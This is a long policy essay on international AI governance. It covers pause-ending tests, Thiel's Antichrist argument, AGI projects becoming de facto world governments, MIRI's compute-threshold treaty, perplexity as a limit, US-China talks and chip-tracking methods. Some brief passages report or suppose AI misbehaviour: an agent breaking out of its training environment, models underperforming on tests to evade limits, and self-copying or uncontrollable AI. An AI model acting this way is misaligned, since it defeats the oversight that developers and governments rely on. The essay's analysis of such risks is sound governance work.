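Carlsmith's test for ending a pause weighs the risks of waiting against the risk from AI, so nobody has to prove that AI is safe. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1 per cent. If safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the relevant figure.

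Suppose that the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent, and that each year of research during a pause removes a tenth of what remains. The first year cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, and the eleventh by 0.7. Somebody who counted only the lives of people now alive would end the pause after about ten years, while somebody who cared only about civilisation's survival would wait almost thirty. Matthew Barnett expects a pause of about that length to produce a police state.

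Officials whose jobs depend on the ban may not want to end it, whatever the result of the calculation. Carlsmith suggests *sunset clauses*, under which powers expire unless governments renew them. Supporters of the ban would then have to win the argument again at each renewal. But an enforcer that had become strong enough could ignore the clause.

### Peter Thiel on "peace and safety"

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, has made the best-known recent case against a world state, arguing in religious terms. He gave four lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco between 16 September and 6 October 2025 (Colsy 2026, *Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures*), and recordings leaked. He and Sam Wolfe then wrote an essay in First Things, *Voyages to the End of the World*, and Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026. A second essay followed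 in July, and *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg 2026) describes it in detail.

In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is Christ's great enemy at the end of the world. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that such a figure aspires to rule the world through a single state. In his account, the Antichrist is a popular administrator who promises "peace and safety", a New Testament phrase, and uses the fear of nuclear war, climate change and AI to justify sweeping authority. Thiel's model is a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a humanitarian who wins the world's affection before he rules it.

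Without the theology, the argument needs three premises: frightened people will accept worldwide institutions they would otherwise refuse; treaties, common regulations and AI moratoriums will give a later ruler much of the machinery he needs; and the people who build this machinery need not intend that result. Thiel therefore calls campaigners such as Greta Thunberg and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky the Antichrist's unwitting "legionnaires". He thinks the process is well under way, and The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist 'Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.'* quotes him on the tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions that governments have introduced since 2000.

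Caplan warned in 2008 that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for a world government. Thiel adds that the ruler may be kind, popular and apparently reasonable. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a harmless institution would look the same at first. The theory also groups together very different arrangements, such as a common reporting standard, which gives nobody the power to rule, and an army that can enter any country, which does.

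Lichtenberg objects that the theory prevents debate, since nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with people they consider servants of the Antichrist. He also finds the theory suspiciously convenient for Thiel, an investor whose companies benefit from light regulation. Thiel's interests are a reason to check his premises, but they do not make the premises false. Thiel does not deny that the world could end in catastrophe. First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic* reports that he sees the central political choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon".

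### A world government without a treaty

Caplan, Matthew Barnett and Belrose all compare a worldwide regime with a future in which governments stay independent. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a reason to doubt that comparison in *AGI and World Government* (2026). It argues that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a world government without a treaty.

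The argument assumes that developers can make AI obey. Somebody must then decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AGI quickly improves into superintelligence, the board will control abilities that nobody else has. It might use them to automate 99 per cent of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage competing projects. The board could share this power, but nobody could force it to.

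Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how little the project relies on outsiders. Forethought thinks an extreme case cannot be ruled out on the evidence. In 2008, Caplan thought the possibility highly implausible, because modern communications would stop the first country from keeping a breakthrough to itself for long enough. The short lead of American models over Chinese ones supports his view, unless AI begins to speed up its own development.

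A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, since its government can monitor it and take it over by force. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips. A coalition would be harder to restrain from outside, because it could include most potential opponents and the whole chip supply chain. But its members could oppose any one of them that became authoritarian. Forethought therefore leans towards a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes, under an interim arrangement that expires after some years. It holds these views weakly and accepts that other considerations might outweigh them.

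One reason for leaving out non-democracies comes from a survey of 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to take part. Everyone outside the coalition would still live under a power they could not vote out. Forethought wants the coalition to give outsiders large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, partly because frightened governments might steal the AI, neglect safety to catch up or launch attacks. It is hard to see how those assurances could be credible once the project could disarm everyone. The interim arrangement has the same weakness, because nobody outside the coalition could make it give up power on the agreed date.

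### Which path is more likely to end in one ruler?

The risk that a safety regime could produce permanent rule is not enough reason to reject it if an unregulated race could do the same. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, argues this in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI concedes that the treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but judges this risk smaller than the authoritarian risk on the current trajectory. Carlsmith is less sure. He thinks a slower pace could give societies time to build checks on AI-powered governments, but international restraint could also concentrate AI in fewer hands, and he does not know which effect is larger.

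Suppose a treaty has a 20 per cent chance of growing into a single world state, which then has Caplan's 25 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny. The treaty's risk is then 5 per cent. Suppose also that without the treaty, one project has a 20 per cent chance of dominating the world, and whoever controls it has a 50 per cent chance of keeping that power for good. The risk from racing is then 10 per cent, twice that of the treaty. If the chance of domination is only 5 per cent, the risk from racing falls to 2.5 per cent and the treaty is more dangerous. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the chance that the race continues despite the treaty.

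Protection from extinction could justify a regime that was more likely to become permanent. Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that a system of world governance would lower the risk of extinction by preventing great-power wars, ending arms races and making cooperation easier. If Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century applied to every century, the total risk over a thousand years would be 84 per cent, much higher than Caplan's 25 per cent. But the 84 per cent assumes that the danger never declines by itself, and a world state would not remove all of it.

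Jebari and Adler treat a voluntary union of states and a centralised world state as similar because both would reduce extinction risk. But the difference matters greatly for the risk of permanent rule. None of the four objections they answer is about tyranny. They see a world system's potential to remain stable for centuries as an advantage, while Caplan fears a world state for the same reason.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes a way to avoid a single ruler. States would place their most destructive weapons under controls that several separate authorities must agree to release, and no central government would hold the weapons. This may suit nuclear warheads, which sit unused, better than AI systems that people rely on every day.

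Much of the disagreement comes down to four premises:

| Premise | If it is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI soon becomes cheap to train | Enforcers must watch researchers and their ideas | Watching large data centres may be enough |
| Making AI safe takes decades | A ban must outlast the period when controls on chips work | A pause of a few years may be enough |
| Rivals can check each other's AI without learning its secrets | Approval can stay separate from control | Whoever approves the most capable AI may also hold it |
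| A short lead lets one project dominate | Racing can also end in permanent rule | Independent governments can survive a race |

The first and last premises are in tension. If dangerous AI is cheap and widespread, a ban needs intrusive policing, but no single project is likely to dominate. If only a few enormous data centres can produce it, one project might dominate, but inspectors could monitor them without watching everybody else. Both premises could still be true at different times, since AI that only one project can afford to build this year may be cheap enough for thousands of people a decade later.

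## A narrow worldwide prohibition with national freedom above it

A worldwide enforcer has less power to abuse if it has only a few rules to enforce. This is an argument for a *floor*, a short list of worldwide prohibitions above which each jurisdiction sets its own rules. The floor might forbid anyone to train an AI system that could escape human control, while national governments decided about privacy, copyright, hiring and chatbots for children. Governments could keep learning from each other's survivable mistakes, and a developer could not avoid the most important rules by moving to another jurisdiction. But the list might grow, which would give the enforcer more power to abuse.

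### Utopias with a weak centre

The philosopher Robert Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with his "framework for utopia". He doubted that any one kind of society could be best for Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra alike. He argued that people should therefore be free to found whatever communities they like, including very strict ones, as long as members can leave. A central authority would stop communities from attacking each other, settle their disputes and protect the right to leave, but it could not impose a way of life on anyone.

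An AI project that has not yet harmed anyone is a harder case, because it only poses a risk. Nozick argues earlier in the book that people may forbid an act that might harm them, but must then compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. If they stop an epileptic from driving, for example, they owe him some help getting around. By the same reasoning, if a country gives up an AI project that would probably have been harmless, the countries that the ban protects owe it compensation.

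Chandran Kukathas gives central authority an even smaller role. *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes a society of many authorities that tolerate each other, like islands in a common sea, with nobody in charge of the whole. Communities may be illiberal as long as their members can leave. But toleration does little to protect the other communities if one of them is developing a pathogen that could spread to them.

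Scott Alexander's blog post *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) imagines islands where like-minded people found communities of every kind under a weak central government called UniGov. UniGov prevents wars, makes sure that children know they may leave, and handles *externalities*, the harms that one community does to others. A ban on catastrophic AI would fit under externalities, but so would a ban on almost anything else, because low taxes, cheap exports and offensive films all affect neighbouring communities. A narrow worldwide prohibition therefore needs a stricter test than whether an activity affects others.

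### What belongs in the floor

The worldwide prohibition should cover an act only if its harm would cross borders, nobody could reverse it, and the jurisdiction that allowed the act could not insure against it. If the harm stays within the jurisdiction, the people who suffer it may be able to change the rule. If the harm is reversible, other governments can learn from it, as they did from thalidomide. If the jurisdiction can insure against the harm, foreign victims get compensation, and the premium gives developers a reason to take care.

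No small host country could pay for the damage from a global catastrophe. A country with half a per cent of the world economy produces just over $500 billion a year. If a project it allowed did $100 trillion of damage, compensating the victims would take the country's entire output for more than 150 years. Insurers could not cover the loss either, and if enough people died, there would be nobody to compensate.

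A biased hiring system fails the test, because its victims mostly live under the government that allowed it, and that government can order the employer to stop and pay damages. The harm from a chatbot that spreads lies in a neighbouring country crosses a border, but that country can block the chatbot. A model that lets a small group design a pandemic virus meets all three conditions, and so does a system that nobody can bring back under control.

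A harder case is a government that uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove. Its people may never recover, but the harm stays within its borders unless it can also subdue other countries, so the test leaves this case out of the worldwide prohibition. People who fear permanent rule above all may find that hard to accept. But prohibiting such surveillance worldwide would require an enforcer that could overrule governments on how they police their own citizens, and that enforcer could itself become a tyranny.

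The test also leaves out probability, so two governments can accept it and still disagree about whether a particular training run could end in catastrophe. A ban on catastrophes alone would come too late, so a useful prohibition has to forbid some earlier step that is harmless in itself. How early that step comes largely determines how much freedom countries keep.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed example is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has a full text of fifteen articles with commentary. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already offered a draft that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

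The draft's sole purpose is to prohibit anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft also restricts the steps that might lead to it. It presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

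The limits depend on the number of FLOP in a training run. MIRI calculates how long each run would take on sixteen H100s, a widely used NVIDIA chip. The rental costs below assume $2 per chip per hour.

| Size of training run | Time on 16 H100s | Approximate rent | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Up to a week | Up to $5,600 | No oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | A week to two years | $5,600 to $560,000 | Needs approval and monitoring |
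| Above 10^24 FLOP | More than two years | More than $560,000 | Banned, with possible exemptions for safe uses |

Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. People could continue using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 FLOP.

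A worldwide prohibition with one narrow purpose can still restrict ordinary work considerably. Suppose a Brazilian hospital wants to train a model on its medical scans with 10^23 FLOP. On sixteen H100s this would take about ten weeks and cost about $56,000. The hospital would have to show its code and data to an international technical body and use only methods on an approved list. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would then each have to visit the facility and give written permission. The technical body could make this easier by granting medical projects a presumption of approval, but the United States or China could veto that.

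MIRI's draft also restricts research. Governments would have to stop or monitor work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. They would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track who employs them and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI thinks this monitoring is feasible because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a useful idea could come from any of them. Matthew Barnett feared that a ban would eventually lead to monitoring of researchers, but under MIRI's draft that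 monitoring would begin at the start.

An Executive Council would run the system, initially made up of only the United States and China, which could admit other members. The Council would act by consensus, so neither country could turn the system against the other, but together they could turn it against everyone else. Other countries in the treaty could recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council could amend the treaty without their consent, so two foreign governments would set the minimum rules for about 190 countries.

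The treaty has no expiry date. MIRI suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have a several-year record of solving problems in *alignment*, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. By then, experts should also agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments should have strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project for developing AI cautiously. MIRI says this could take decades.

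World leaders might also insist on solving other problems before ending the ban, including unemployment and the concentration of power. Unemployment does not meet the test for inclusion in the worldwide ban, because countries can deal with it separately and learn from each other. Keeping the ban until unemployment was solved would give it a second purpose, even if the list of forbidden acts stayed the same. Ending the ban through the globally monitored project would not return the most advanced AI to national governments, because the project would be a new central institution.

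A member could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The remaining members would still treat the ban as binding on it.

### Lighter floors

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. With less than four weeks left, governments have no such binding agreement.

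The call left the exact list of prohibitions to governments, but its organisers gave examples. Letting AI launch nuclear weapons and building AI that copies itself without human approval both plausibly meet the test for a worldwide prohibition. Mass surveillance and social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour, mostly do not. A long list may attract more signatures, since people fear different things, but it also gives governments more to disagree about and adds to the work of enforcement.

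These red lines forbid uses and behaviour rather than amounts of computing power. They would leave the Brazilian hospital and nearly all researchers unrestricted. But they are much harder to check in advance, because inspectors can count chips but may not discover that a system can copy itself until it has done so.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) propose an international organisation that would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. Each government would license and inspect its own developers, and certified countries would restrict trade with the rest. Similarly, in civil aviation, an international body audits national aviation authorities instead of inspecting every aircraft. Under this proposal, Brazil's regulator would decide about the hospital, and no American or Chinese official would need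 to see its data.

This leaves much less power at the centre, but it relies on governments to be honest about developers they may want to protect. One lenient regulator that kept its certificate could endanger everybody. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a military project could go ahead outside it. Certification suits a world where governments mainly need help supervising private companies. MIRI's draft fits better if the governments themselves might cheat, and it is intrusive largely because it assumes they might.

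### Why a narrow floor may widen

A training limit permits more capable AI every year if algorithms keep improving. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. It then falls by a factor of *F* in ln *F* / ln *r* years. MIRI uses *r* = 3. A capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need 10^22 after ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years, and developers could then train it without oversight.

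MIRI does not expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be dangerous with current algorithms, so this would not be a catastrophe in itself. But if training a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP today, the compute required would fall below the ban threshold in 4.2 years and below the monitoring threshold in 8.4.

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), whose work is also the source of the eight-month halving time that Carlsmith cites, so the two figures are a single piece of evidence. Later estimates differ:

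- Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year, which would shorten 4.2 years to 3.3.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models by their test scores, found rates that were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.
- Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 depended on scale. They came largely from the switch to the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute. Small models had improved much more slowly than people assumed.

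Gundlach and colleagues' result matters most here because a run of 10^22 FLOP is small by current standards. A dangerous capability might therefore take considerably longer than the formula suggests to become trainable with that little compute. But progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, or about 1.8 years of progress at the usual rate. Another jump like that would reduce the 4.2 years to 2.4, possibly with little warning.

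The limit on unmonitored chips would weaken in the same way. Sixteen H100s now take two years to perform 10^24 FLOP. With a hundredfold gain in efficiency, they would produce an equally capable model in a week. To keep the time at two years, the limit would have to fall to about a sixth of one H100, roughly the power of one high-end gaming card from 2022, and inspectors would then have to monitor what people do on their home computers.

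An enforcer can leave the threshold unchanged and accept more capable AI each year, keep lowering it until it covers computers in private homes, or stop the research that makes algorithms better. MIRI calls monitoring consumer computers morally undesirable and doubts it is possible, so its draft restricts research, which it describes as a regrettable necessity. Matthew Barnett would probably call the research restrictions the beginning of the police state he warned about. He and MIRI largely agree on the mechanism but disagree about whether the restrictions could stay confined to a few thousand specialists.

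The draft puts some limits on the ban's growth. In an emergency, the head of the technical body may immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted size of chip clusters or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it. Either country can therefore block any lasting change, including an expansion of the ban. If they deadlock while algorithms improve, the ban gradually stops working.

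Past treaties give some reason to think that a floor can stay narrow. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and the countries that signed it did not set up a global inspectorate to find them. Governments have never amended the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but its inspections have expanded. In 1997, after Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from inspectors, the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a model agreement that lets them look for undeclared nuclear material, and most states have since accepted it. Nuclear inspectors also have an easier task than AI inspectors would, because nobody has found a way to cut the uranium needed for a bomb by even a third every year.

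### Measuring capability instead of compute

A limit on what a model can do would not need to change each time algorithms improved. MIRI would prefer such a limit, but says that nobody can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do. A test can reveal a dangerous ability only once the model already exists.

OpenAI proposed a compromise in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), suggested comparing models by *perplexity*, a measure of how well they predict text. Developers first *pretrain* a language model by having it predict the next fragment of a huge body of text. The model's *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is e^loss, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as somebody guessing the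 result of a coin toss.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses for OpenAI's models, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The step from 0.76 to 0.70 is smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so a limit set slightly too high could allow the abilities it was meant to prevent.

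Perplexity has two advantages over FLOP. It accounts for better algorithms, which lower the loss that a given amount of compute can reach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such measure and quotes a commenter who prefers it to compute for this reason. Developers can also forecast it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company could therefore know before a large training run whether the result was likely to cross a limit.

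Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, based a policy on this measure. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on a series of limits and to cross each one only after showing that they have enough safeguards. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But they did not say where to set this limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. They said that OpenAI paused work on its strongest models in September because an AI agent had broken out of its training environment.

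Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that limits based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more *reinforcement learning*. This later stage of training rewards a model for good results and does not affect its pretraining loss.

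The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives his best example. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference in capability arose after pretraining. Kaplan warns that relying more on reinforcement learning may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI isn't comparable to a loss of 0.76 at Anthropic.

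A shared test text would fix the last problem, as long as nobody could train on it or study it in advance. The objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. A limit on loss would have to come with a limit on later training, which regulators would probably measure in FLOP, and that would bring back the problem perplexity was meant to solve.

Anthropic has suggested measuring the development process as well. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The first measure could give early warning that AI was starting to speed up its own development, which a limit on any single model might miss.

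| Yardstick | Can a developer know it before training? | What would an outside inspector need? | How could a developer get round it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Access to the chips | Better algorithms |
| Perplexity | Approximately | The pretrained model and a secret shared text | More reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | No | The finished model | A model that underperforms in tests |
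| AI's share of AI research | Only as a trend | Access to the company's internal records | Counting the work differently |

Companies that want to cooperate can use all four measures. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have, which would make the last three much more informative. States that distrust each other, however, may refuse to let a rival's inspectors examine their best models. Compute is the crudest measure, but inspectors can check it by monitoring chips, without seeing a developer's models or internal research records. A floor between rival states will probably have to start with compute and use the other measures as evidence for when to change the threshold.

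### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the closest the two countries have come to a shared minimum prohibition, since it rules out a specific use of AI that could cause irreversible harm across borders. But it is a political statement, with no means of checking that either side complies.

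AI came up again in the economic talks before the September 2026 summit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, adds that they planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

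The White House called its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but they are not a negotiation over the kind of system that MIRI wants to ban. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and that the Chinese statement calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both versions describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the two countries had launched the dialogue.

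None of the September commitments forbids anything. An incident channel might stop one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, and MIRI recommends hotlines between American and Chinese officials among its early steps. The American-Soviet hotline is an encouraging precedent, because the two countries agreed to set it up in June 1963 and signed the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than seven weeks later. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them both.

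Even a binding agreement would gain only limited time if it covered just the United States and China. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

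## Using the chip supply chain as the point of control

Any limit on training compute depends on chips, and only a handful of companies can make the best ones. The supply chain for AI chips has several *chokepoints*, which are stages with so few suppliers that whoever controls those suppliers controls the later stages. If the governments that control these chokepoints could stop a dangerous project by refusing to supply it, they would not need police in every country, and the world might have coordinated control without a world government.

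### From lithography machines to data centres

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto discs of silicon, a process called lithography. The finest circuits need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. It sells a few dozen a year, for roughly $200 million or more each. Its most important customer is TSMC in Taiwan, which made over 90 per cent of the world's advanced chips in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

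An AI processor sits idle while it waits for data, so it is placed beside stacks of very fast *high-bandwidth memory*. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of this memory. A packaging plant, again often TSMC's, then joins the memory to the processor.

Most companies that design AI chips are American and own no advanced chip factories. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* gives their shares of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, using Stanford University figures.

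| Stage | Main companies | Home state | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | All |
| Fabrication of advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan | Over 90% (2023) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Nearly all |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon | United States | 67%, 18% and 11% of capacity |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | 71% of AI compute |

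Nvidia is not a chokepoint by itself, because Google's chips are a real alternative. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google produce them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Together, those chips had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) says that chip production now limits how fast companies can add computing power, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. IFP, another American think tank, identifies the scarce inputs as advanced wafers (the silicon discs), high-bandwidth memory and packaging. A government that controlled any one of these could therefore delay even a well-funded AI project.

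### A few objects instead of whole populations

Training a frontier model may take between 10,000 and 100,000 AI chips, according to Peter Barnett. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips use about 150 megawatts, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes. A project of that size leaves purchase orders and power contracts, and satellites can photograph the building.

Inspectors of such buildings learn nothing about what most people read or say to each other. Bostrom's imagined system of cameras and microphones would have to cover about eight billion people, while inspectors of new AI chips would have to cover a small number of factories. Refusing to supply chips can also stop a project before it starts, so it does not depend on catching anyone afterwards.

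But controlling chips works only before a model exists. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone, because ordinary training leaves copies and saved checkpoints on many chips. If someone had already trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters, and controlling chips would lose much of its advantage.

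### Licences, registries and inspections

The oldest tool is the *export licence*, a government's permission to send a product to a particular customer. The United States applies its licensing rules even to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sells in Malaysia. Its *foreign direct product rule* covers certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, and advanced chips almost always qualify.

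A licence covers a sale, but a chip can change hands many times afterwards. A *registry* would record each chip's serial number, owner and approved location, and inspectors could then check whether it was still there. Both tools are simple, but how well they work depends on the details. For example, announcing an inspection gives a smuggler time to borrow the missing chips from someone else.

### How a location check works

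In a *ping-based location check*, a trusted server sends a random number to the chip. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's greatest possible distance from the server is

d = c × t / 2

where *t* is the time for the round trip and *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second.

If a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets the answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because the signal can't travel faster than light. This rules out the island of Hainan, in the far south of China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away, and the Chinese mainland, which is farther. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 1,000 kilometres, but a regulator who wants proof should use the 1,500-kilometre limit.

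A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but cannot speed it up. A fast answer therefore limits how far away the chip can be, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. A slow answer proves little, because the network may just be busy. The method also fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and uses another device to answer from the approved site.

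IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found that delay-based checks are less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and that a software version would cost under $1 million to set up. The checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

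### Comparing the methods

In 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, published a study of ways to find out where chips are. Feldgoise describes it in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?* They compared five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- inspections by mail
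- inspections by video
- software for managing inventories
- geolocation, which includes GPS, ping-based checks and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

Each method was judged on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

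The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. CSET concludes that the best system would probably rely on ping-based checks, with a small number of physical inspections.

The result is robust across ten million simulations, but only within the range of costs and smuggling methods that the team assumed. Chips detected per dollar is also a better measure for export controls than for a ban on dangerous training. A method can score well by finding 5,000 chips in small offices, but for enforcing a ban it matters most to find the one warehouse with 50,000. Feldgoise says that location checks would deter some smuggling but that nobody can know how much.

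Nvidia has begun to adopt the idea. Voltgrid News reports that the company will require cloud companies outside the United States to verify where their chips are, but has given no start date. Its tracking software covers about 100,000 chips. In Southeast Asia, cloud companies must join a monitoring programme to become official partners, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A company can impose these terms without a new law, but it can also drop them if they reduce its sales.

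### Chips that enforce limits

A location check reveals where a chip is but does not stop it from working. Engineers have proposed chip designs that could stop it. With *offline licensing*, a chip needs a digitally signed licence to run. Each licence covers a certain amount of computation, after which the chip needs another. In 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed a more flexible design, in which a tamper-resistant processor beside the AI chip checks that the chip's work follows an agreed set of rules.

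Such a system could require several parties to approve each licence or rule change. Suppose three governments each hold a key, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance per year of coming under the control of someone who would misuse it.

| Signatures needed | Chance that misused keys could license a forbidden run | Chance that misused keys could block every licence |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 14% | 0.01% |
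| Any two | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring two signatures therefore protects fairly well against both dangers, as long as the key holders are independent. Two governments that always act together would control everyone's chips. A flaw in the mechanism could also let a hacker switch off a country's AI, which is one reason Nvidia says it wants no kill switches in its products.

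Barnett says that monitoring mechanisms must still advance beyond prototypes and be able to withstand attacks by states. Withstanding such attacks is hard because a government can take its own chips apart in a laboratory with no inspector present.

### How many chips do smugglers get into China?

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so there is some evidence of how many chips can get past such a rule. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but does not name the source.

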